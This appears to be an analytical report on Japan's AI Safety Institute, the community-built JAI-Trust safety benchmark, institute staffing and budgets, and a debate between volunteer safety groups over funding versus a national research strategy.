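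Companies still had to turn the guides' general advice into test questions and run them. In September 2025 J-AISI released a free, open-source tool with ready-made questions and data, which companies can adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, and more than 30 organisations have taken part in working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. These numbers show some interest from industry, but they don't measure how many companies changed a product after testing it.

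Other organizations made some of the products that J-AISI publishes or distributes. The Cabinet Office notes that J-AISI contracted NEC and others to build a tool that automatically checks whether an AI produces harmful output, then published it under its own name. NII created data for making Japanese models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries. Commissioning work is normal for a small agency, but it makes the length of J-AISI's publication list a poor guide to its own technical ability.

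The joint tests abroad involve more direct evaluation. J-AISI belongs to a ten-member network that first met in November 2024 and includes the American and British institutes and the European Union. Members compare ways of testing AI systems, and in their second joint exercise they studied how to evaluate models across languages. That matters for Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Japanese. The network published reports on its second and third exercises in July 2025. The Cabinet Office credits J-AISI with leading the network's joint-testing work.

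On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. The two agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks to measure capabilities and risks, and discuss where AI is heading. The published terms do not guarantee J-AISI access to models before release. According to the Cabinet Office, the American institute has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for pre-release testing, and the British institute has privileged access to leading models. The Cabinet Office hopes that J-AISI will eventually evaluate new products from companies that sign memorandums with it.

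### JAI-Trust: building a benchmark from the bottom up

J-AISI's most ambitious technical project began largely outside the institute. At a symposium held by NII's centre for large language models in summer 2025, developers and researchers agreed that Japan needed a safety benchmark made by the community. About 60 people came to the launch meeting that autumn. The NII centre mainly funded the project, now called JAI-Trust, until J-AISI took it over in fiscal 2026. In its annual report, J-AISI says that it "led the launch". Whether it did depends partly on which organisation is credited with the work of the project's leader, Satoshi Sekine, who works for both.

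A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing systems. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust 日本の生成AIの安全性とセキュリティーのベンチマーク構築プロジェクト* ("A project to build safety and security benchmarks for Japanese generative AI"), argues against leaving a benchmark to a single organisation. He says companies find it hard to judge their own models, or may not do so honestly, and no organisation knows enough about every use of AI to set reliable standards for all of them. He adds that nobody can impose a definition of safety, so any definition needs the public's eventual acceptance.

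The work goes from general concerns to concrete tests in several steps:

- Volunteers from companies, universities and government divide the subject into areas. By May 2026 there were ten subgroups, including bias, false information, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), leaks of private data, AI agents, robotics and agriculture.
- Each subgroup decides what a safe system should do in its area and prepares sample data. People from NTT lead the work on risks from conversations with AI, for example, and the national agricultural research organisation leads on farming.
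- The project turns the samples into larger datasets and writes software that runs the tests and scores the answers.
- Developers and other users then comment on the tests, and the subgroups revise them.

The project had 122 active members on Slack on 18 May 2026. Its budget goes to computing, data and tools, and most participants are unpaid. IPA's *「AI安全性ベンチマーク構築に係る計算環境サービス提供業務(Google Cloud)」に係る一般競争入札* (2026), a tender for the project's cloud computing, calls for continued use of machines with eight Nvidia A100 chips each until April 2027. This is enough computing power to run experiments on existing models but far too little to train a leading one.

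JAI-Trust has made more progress on organisation than on results. At its progress meeting in May 2026, Sekine described half a year of work and invited more people to join, but gave no scores for any model. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) ("Promoting a fundamental strengthening of AISI") sets targets for benchmark work in nearly the same areas. The targets for March 2027 are three published datasets, one published evaluation program, and a scheme for certifying AI systems.

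The bottom-up method creates a potential conflict of interest, because several participating companies build or sell AI and are helping to write a test that they may later have to pass. Outside researchers and public bodies reduce this problem but don't remove it. METI's plan also calls for publishing pairs of datasets, one for training models and one with very similar questions for evaluating them. A developer could train a model on the first and score well on the second without making the model safer in unfamiliar situations. If J-AISI uses the benchmark for certification, it will probably need to keep some questions unpublished.

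### Staff and money

The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at J-AISI in April 2026, including people who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN. Koskinen still put the number at about 30 in August. On 19 December 2025, a digital policy committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had urged the government to raise it to 60, and on the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told ministers to aim for about 200, on the scale of the British institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has J-AISI reaching 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for 200.

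Its comparison with the British and American institutes shows the gap:

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including concurrent posts | More than 200, about 90 of them specialists (September 2025) | About 30 (2024) |
| Target | 60, then 100, with an ambition of 200 | 300 | 80 |
| Budget cited | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion | $10 million (fiscal 2024) |

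The American figures in the table are old, and J-AISI's annual report puts the American institute's staff at about 60. The table also leaves out the ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) that Japan's fiscal 2025 supplementary budget set aside to strengthen J-AISI. That is 23 times the earlier sum. Britain's initial £100 million covered two years, so Japan's spending is for now close to Britain's starting rate.

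The ¥8.8 billion is for specific projects, and much of the work will go to other organisations. The Cabinet Office lists four uses:

- developing ways to test the safety of AI output, mainly in Japanese, for companies to use;
- writing safety guidelines for AI agents and making tools to check them;
- paying AIST for research, guidelines and standards on robots that work alongside people;
- studying how to test frontier models (the most capable AI systems), agents and robots before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

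J-AISI's funding is also a small part of what the government is spending to promote AI. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* ("AI measures in the economic package") puts all AI spending in the same supplementary budget at ¥438 billion, so J-AISI's share is 2%. A supplementary budget is a weak basis for permanent jobs. The party committee asked for regular funding from both the Cabinet Office and METI, and for the Cabinet Office to become one of J-AISI's supervisors. In April the Cabinet Office was still considering both changes. Making it a supervisor would require a new law.

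J-AISI finds it difficult to hire even with funding. In its annual report, it attributes this to a shortage of AI specialists and the limits on public servants' pay. The party committee wants the institute to be free to offer higher salaries. In the meantime, the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance, three on security, three on administration, one on foreign relations and one on a survey of how people use AI. The Cabinet Office says most of the other recruits will be researchers.

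### Koskinen's criticisms

Koskinen argues, partly from conversations with J-AISI staff and people close to them, that the institute has plenty of money but cannot use it well. His own group is one of the volunteer groups that would like some of that money to close their funding gap. Documents from J-AISI and its supervising ministries support some of his points better than others.

Koskinen thinks that J-AISI cannot act freely because METI and IPA want to attract investment in building more capable AI. The documents support much of this. METI's plan for the new money lists higher private investment in AI as its intended result. Saito (2026), a Cabinet Office official, opened a March 2026 talk to J-AISI's working groups, *AISIへの期待* ("Expectations of AISI"), with Japan's low use of AI and its private AI investment, which is less than a hundredth of America's. But wanting investment does not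 have to prevent serious testing, since customers may buy more AI if they trust it. The two aims would conflict if J-AISI found a serious danger in a product that the government wanted companies to adopt. No such case has become public.

He is right that Murakami leads the institute part-time, since she also holds two senior jobs at Sompo. But the official overview does not support his further claim that many of J-AISI's leaders are still executives at large technology companies. Sompo is an insurer, and the overview lists no company posts for the other senior staff. Murakami's limited time is a clearer problem than any conflict of interest, though Sompo uses AI heavily and has a stake in the rules.

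Koskinen also says that much of the staff comes through ordinary government channels and that many of them know and care little about AI safety. The official figures confirm that the institute relies on borrowed staff, and the 13 requested secondments will increase that reliance, but the figures don't measure interest in the subject. Some of the staff already know a great deal about AI, including the researchers who split their time with RIKEN. The short postings may do more harm than any lack of interest, because officials who leave after a year or two take much of what they have learned with them.

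The criticism about grants is correct, but making grants has never been one of J-AISI's stated roles. Under METI's plan, money goes from the Cabinet Office through METI to IPA, which pays companies under contract. For its cloud computing, IPA accepts bids only from suppliers that are registered for government work and have certified information security, and it chooses the lowest valid bid. A volunteer group would struggle to meet such conditions. Independent researchers can join JAI-Trust and help shape its tests, but it does not pay them a salary.

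Koskinen credits J-AISI with making Japan a neutral party in discussions of AI safety in Asia and beyond, and thinks this could help the United States and China cooperate. J-AISI has some claim to the neutral role, having trained officials from South-East Asia and held an international forum with the Cabinet Office in January 2026. The prospect of helping the two countries cooperate is more speculative, because China does not belong to the network of institutes and is not on J-AISI's list of its main foreign contacts in fiscal 2025.

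Koskinen's most serious criticism is that J-AISI has published no evaluations of frontier models. The joint exercises produced reports on how to test AI, but J-AISI has not issued its own assessment of a leading model's dangers. The Cabinet Office was even blunter, writing in April that J-AISI had been unable to build its own tools or carry out its own evaluations, did not check models for hidden backdoors, and had produced only guides for companies. It blamed a lack of staff and money. The Cabinet Office had reason to be harsh, since it was arguing for a larger institute and a bigger role for itself, but J-AISI's annual report also lists in-house evaluation among its future tasks.

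That work has now begun, again through a contractor. A Tokyo start-up is building an evaluation environment for frontier models under contract with J-AISI and the Cabinet Office, along with a framework for safely testing models like Claude Mythos. One of its engineers, who wants Japan to adopt a national strategy for the field, doubts that the agencies know what they want from it. The roadmap calls for J-AISI to build its test environment first and then use it to examine the most dangerous forms of misuse by fiscal 2028. J-AISI has not yet published such a test, so Koskinen's criticism still applies.

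## New groups, about 80 events and the dispute over money, 2025 to 2026

J-AISI makes no grants, so its ¥8.8 billion does not reach the volunteers. In August 2026 Koskinen estimated that Japan's other AI safety groups together employed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people, and asked for $2.1 million to raise that to 44. That same month, an engineer from the same community replied that Japan lacked a strategy more than money.

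Koskinen spent about 120 hours researching the groups' finances, published his spreadsheet and offered to correct mistakes. He also runs one of the groups that would receive the money, and he labelled his figures "estimates by an interested party". His figures are the only public source on the size or budget of most of the groups.

### The groups in 2026

Koskinen's list, without J-AISI, looks like this:

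| Group | People | Work | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Technical safety research | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Technical research and governance | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences | Almost none |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Monthly panel talks, outreach to researchers | Almost none |
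| AGI Hub | 4 board members | Public awareness, discussion of existential risk | $1,250 a month for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | A 14-week technical course | About half a full-time post |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Student chapters, hackathons, translation, events | Almost none |

The rows add up to 104, but the number of individuals is probably lower, because one person could easily appear in two rows. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, for example, is by an engineer who does research with Shiba AI, teaches a safety course and works at a start-up. A "researcher" at Shiba may therefore have a full-time job elsewhere. The lab has presented work at ICML and ICLR, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, which is impressive for a group with no money. Koskinen does not say how many papers there were, or whether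 they were in the main programmes or the smaller workshops.

AGI Hub's $1,250 a month is $15,000 a year, well under half of what Koskinen gives as the average mid-career researcher's salary in Japan, $40,000. It is either a part-time wage or a very low full-time one. AGI Hub and TARA account for at most 1.5 of the 2.5 paid posts, and the list does not show where the rest are.

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is the best documented of the newer groups. It began in Australia and teaches ARENA, a hands-on curriculum in the engineering skills used in technical AI safety research. According to *Announcing TARA*, participants meet in their own city every Saturday for 14 weeks, write code in pairs and finish with a project. They study how language models are built and how to examine their inner workings and evaluate them. The course is free and suits people who cannot leave a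 job or move abroad for a full-time programme.

Tokyo was one of six cities in the first round of 2026, which ran from March to June. Shortly before it began, the founder reported about 75 accepted participants, an average of 12 or 13 per city (Kyriacos, 2026, *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes*). The engineer reports teaching ARENA to more than 20 students in Tokyo, so if that was TARA's course, the Tokyo group was larger than average. *Zac Broeren's quick takes* (Broeren, 2026) lists Tokyo among 12 possible cities for the second round, with the final choice depending on the number and strength of applicants.

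Broeren also reported that 9 of 15 graduates from 2025 had won a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. The sample is small, and all 15 had taken the course in Melbourne or Sydney. Tokyo has fewer jobs in the field, so graduates there may do worse.

*Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* puts the cost of TARA's 2025 pilot at 899 Australian dollars per participant, which is low partly because the organisers volunteered or were paid from other grants. The 2026 teachers earn 80 Australian dollars an hour for about 13 hours a week. Three teachers working two rounds would together do roughly half a full-time job over a year, which matches Koskinen's figure. But TARA's teachers work online, and each covers about two cities. If Koskinen counted the whole team, he credited Tokyo with teaching that it shares with the rest of the region.

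The two older groups, one meeting in English and the other in Japanese, still work together. AI Safety Tokyo invited Hayashi of ALIGN to present his paper on power-seeking. Its other recent seminars have covered the AI Promotion Act, self-improving systems and "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society to AI slowly rather than in a sudden takeover.

Koskinen's list also leaves out people who work on safety as part of an academic or company job. Ishida's *Join our group at UTokyo!* describes a group of six at the University of Tokyo, including a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students, that studies alignment, auditing and model evaluation. Araya and the start-ups that test AI systems also pay people for related work. The figure of 2.5 therefore covers only the community's own organisations, and Japan as a whole has more paid safety researchers than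 that.

### About 80 events

Koskinen counted about 80 "AI safety related events" in Japan in the year to August 2026. In his post, he did not list the events, say which languages they were in, or explain how closely an event had to concern safety to be counted.

Monthly meetings at AI Safety Tokyo and ALIGN would account for about 24 events. TARA's Saturdays would add 14 for each round if he counted each session. The rest presumably came from student groups, hackathons, companies and universities, and their number depends heavily on what counts as an AI safety event. University of Tokyo's *Building Safe AI* (2026) advertised a public lecture in May, organised by a laboratory for economic security, with room for 172 people. In April, the university and RIKEN held a workshop in Tokyo on statistical methods, including ways to evaluate a model without a full set of correct answers. Japanese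 and British public research funders sponsored it, according to University of Tokyo and RIKEN AIP's *Statistical Safeguarding Workshop 2026* (2026). Both events could reasonably count as AI safety, and neither depended on the volunteer groups.

Commercial hosts also draw crowds. The coding school Le Wagon Tokyo held a panel at Google's offices in Shibuya, with speakers from J-AISI, Araya and Citadel AI, a company that tests AI systems. The event page, *AI Safety*, lists 109 attendees. A follow-up talk by the neuroscientist Ken Mogi, announced in English and Japanese, had 61 registrations. By comparison, AI Safety Tokyo's seminars had averaged seven people. Le Wagon Tokyo's pages give no year, so its events may fall outside Koskinen's count.

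Eighty events would be a lot for a community with so few paid staff, so it is hard to argue that Tokyo lacks activity. But the count is a poor measure of how many people the community reaches, because many of the same people probably attend several events. For example, AI Safety Tokyo lists both Mogi and Citadel AI's co-founder, who spoke on the Shibuya panel, as members.

### The $2.1 million estimate

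The $2.1 million is the difference between the budgets the groups expect for 2027 and the budgets Koskinen thinks would make them most effective. It would pay for about 35 researchers and 10 other staff. He expects the groups could then grow by at least 25% a year. If less money came in, he would cut the two research grants first, because he prefers a range of approaches to one large bet on research.

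Koskinen puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000 a year, based on a salary of 6.5 million yen (about $40,000) plus 50% for taxes, insurance and administration. At that rate, the 41.5 posts needed to go from 2.5 to 44 would cost $2.49 million, before any spending on computing, travel or rent. The $2.1 million would cover only 35 researchers and leave nothing for the 10 other staff.

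The gap between the two figures is about 16% of the higher one, and it has several possible explanations. Organisers and assistants may earn less than researchers, some people may start partway through 2027, and some may receive grants as individuals, without an employer's costs. The groups' existing budgets are close to zero, so they could cover little of the difference. A gap of this size is tolerable in a rough estimate, but it matters to a funder because a group that hires 44 people on a budget for 37 will run short before the year ends.

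Koskinen estimated that an American researcher costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as a Japanese one, based on advertised US salaries of $80,000 to $110,000 for entry-level research jobs plus 30% for the employer's costs. He compared mid-career pay in Japan with entry-level pay in America, so the difference could be larger for people with equal experience. But the Japanese figure of 6.5 million yen is an average for researchers in general. AI Safety Tokyo's members have worked at companies such as Google and Amazon, and engineers like these may have to take a large pay cut to work for that salary.

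The saving also depends on a weak yen. Koskinen's conversion implies about 162 yen to the dollar. At 130 yen, the same researcher would cost $75,000, and the American one would cost only 1.4 to 1.9 times as much.

Koskinen also gives a minimum of $426,000, which he says would remove the groups' worst operational bottlenecks. By his cost estimates, that would pay for about seven full-time people for a year. He would probably change the plan if he raised only that much. He thinks so small a sum would be a bad sign for funding after 2027, and that each dollar would achieve less because a group's first few employees make one another more effective. His concern about later funding will not persuade a funder who has yet to see what the groups can do with paid staff, and funding seven posts for a year would be a cheap way to find out.

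Koskinen's largest claim is that $2.1 million could increase Japan's impact at least tenfold. The number of paid posts would rise almost eighteenfold, but many of the new employees would be people who already do some of the work as volunteers. He has no measure of the impact their extra hours would have.

### Failed applications and lost researchers

People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only very small ones for venue fees succeeded. When he asked people why their applications failed or why they never applied, he heard five main reasons, the most common first:

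- Winning a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work in total.
- The odds look poor, and applicants expect to need ten or more attempts.
- Many people know of only two funders, Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and some do not know that foreign funding exists.
- The plan is not clear enough, especially when a volunteer is trying to turn a part-time activity into a job.
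- Visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from receiving foreign money, and no Japanese organisation can receive it for them.

The last reason has independent support, since visa trouble kept AI Safety Tokyo's founder from seeking grants in 2023. However, all five reasons come from the applicants' side. Koskinen quotes no funder, and a funder might rank unclear plans higher than fourth. Money occasionally comes by other routes. Takeuchi, an independent alignment researcher in Sapporo, has a Catalyst Grant from the research arm of the AI company Cohere.

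Research grants have usually lasted only 6 to 12 months, which puts off people who could get a permanent job at a company. Koskinen says it is common for people to come to Japan from abroad, do independent safety research for about six months, find no funding and leave the field. He knows about a dozen such people. Having talked to roughly a third of the community, he guesses that the true number is two to four times that, or 24 to 48.

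That range is probably too high. People who want funding have good reason to contact the director of AI Safety Tokyo, so he is likely to have met more than a third of them. He also doesn't say over what period people left. But even a dozen departures is a serious loss for a community of about 100, particularly because some of those who left had already completed MATS, ARENA or another selective programme at other people's expense, and Japan got six months of work from that training.

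### One fund for the whole community

Koskinen's solution is regranting, in which one body raises money from large funders and passes it on to smaller groups and individuals. In his example, 20 people who each apply to five funders write 100 applications in total. If each person instead applies once to a local fund, and the fund applies to the five funders on everyone's behalf, the total falls to 25.

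The arithmetic is right, but it probably overstates the time saved. In the example, 20 people make 100 applications, but the people close to Koskinen made only 20 to 25 in 2026. People elsewhere in the community may have made others, but he gives no total. An application on behalf of 20 people also takes longer to write than one for a single project. It also ties everyone's chances together, since all 20 get no money if all five funders refuse.

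The better argument for the fund is that it could do things individuals cannot. It could legally receive foreign money on behalf of people who can't, and the people running it would know the applicants. A trusted local body could, for example, have helped the Long-Term Future Fund's assessor with the Japanese names on JAC2023's guest list. The fund could also help applicants improve vague plans and keep a reserve to support researchers between grants.

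The fund would have to turn people down to be trusted, which is hard in a community this small. The people best placed to judge applications are friends and colleagues of the applicants, and several run groups that want the money. Koskinen does not explain how the fund would deal with this. If it raises only the minimum, he expects running costs of about 6%, or roughly $26,000, which is less than half the cost of one researcher. On that budget, the fund would probably rely on volunteers, as the groups do now, to check applicants, report to foreign donors and follow tax rules in several countries.

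In August, volunteers were doing the paperwork for the new non-profit, and others were working on a physical hub in Tokyo. No funder had committed yet. Koskinen thought money might come from foreign donors, who might have more to give if Anthropic went public, or from J-AISI, which people had already approached without success. Japan's other public money for safety research goes mainly through commissioned projects and computing subsidies for companies and consortia.

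### Strategy before money

In *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, the engineer agrees that money is short but argues that more of it "won't change anything at all" until a country has a "field strategy". The engineer uses this term to mean choosing a research speciality that fits the country's needs, then building expertise and a reputation in it.

The engineer argues that countries such as Japan have too little computing power to bargain with and cannot match American or Chinese salaries, while their companies are adopting frontier models faster than governments can make rules for them. The engineer concludes that such countries should concentrate on testing and verifying the AI systems they import, but is more doubtful about ambitious attempts to understand how models work internally, considering them important but impractical as a basis for regulation.

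Singapore is their main example. It has a state-backed foundation for AI testing, and its AI safety hub has developed a prototype for checking how a model is being run. A project from the hub audited a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and attracted attention in China. The American organisation FAR.AI opened its first foreign office in Singapore in late July 2026.

The engineer also goes too far in treating a published list of research priorities as Singapore's own strategy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities for the whole world. Only 3 of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Singaporean institutions, and its three lead writers are based at Harvard, Cambridge and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, although the Singaporean government supplied four of the seven people in the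 secretariat. The document shows that Singapore is good at bringing experts together, which Japan could learn from, but a list of global priorities does not show where a small country should specialise.

South Korea is a stronger example because its institute has a specific and regular task. The government runs a competition in which Korean teams build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. An official from the Korean institute said it tests each model for performance and safety every six months. J-AISI has nothing comparable to show recruits. The engineer adds that J-AISI staff were absent from the international panels where Korean officials explained their work.

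International events are less reliable evidence of a strategy. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people attended the meeting in Seoul on 6 July. Earlier workshops in the series were held in Singapore and five Western cities, but never in Japan. FAR.AI held this one alongside ICML, which was in the city that week, so its choice of Seoul may have had little to do with Korean policy.

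The Philippines may be the most useful comparison for Japan's volunteers, because independent groups there gained influence without a large state institute. In July 2026 Safe AI Philippines spoke to a working group of the Philippine House of Representatives about a proposed AI law and recommended a new body for technical audits. Koskinen writes that many Japanese decision-makers would like to learn more about AI but lack material in Japanese, so a similar approach might work in Tokyo.

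None of these examples shows that strategy has to come before money. The engineer gives no budgets for the Singaporean hub or the Philippine groups, and the South Korean and Singaporean governments were paying for much of the work. In those two countries, strategy and funding may well have come at the same time.

The engineer has interests here too. Their employer builds testing environments for J-AISI and the Cabinet Office, and could benefit if Japan specialised in testing. The engineer says in the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that the views are their own. They are drafting a field strategy for Japan and asking for comments.

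The two positions conflict most directly over research. Koskinen wants to support about 35 researchers without first deciding which problems Japan should work on. The engineer's objection is strong here, because a funder choosing between 35 proposals needs some view of which research is worth doing, beyond the fact that Japan is cheaper. The objection is much weaker against paying someone to run seminars, translate texts or handle grant paperwork, since those jobs are useful under almost any strategy.

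They agree about more than the engineer's title suggests. Both think J-AISI has money but no clear idea how to use it. Both also want researchers to have a believable career path. The engineer doubts that pay and a low cost of living will attract people without one, and Koskinen says short grants drive them away. A strategy would also cost money, because somebody has to write it and persuade officials to adopt it. Koskinen says that nobody he knows wants to lobby the government in their free time, but that some people would do it for a salary.
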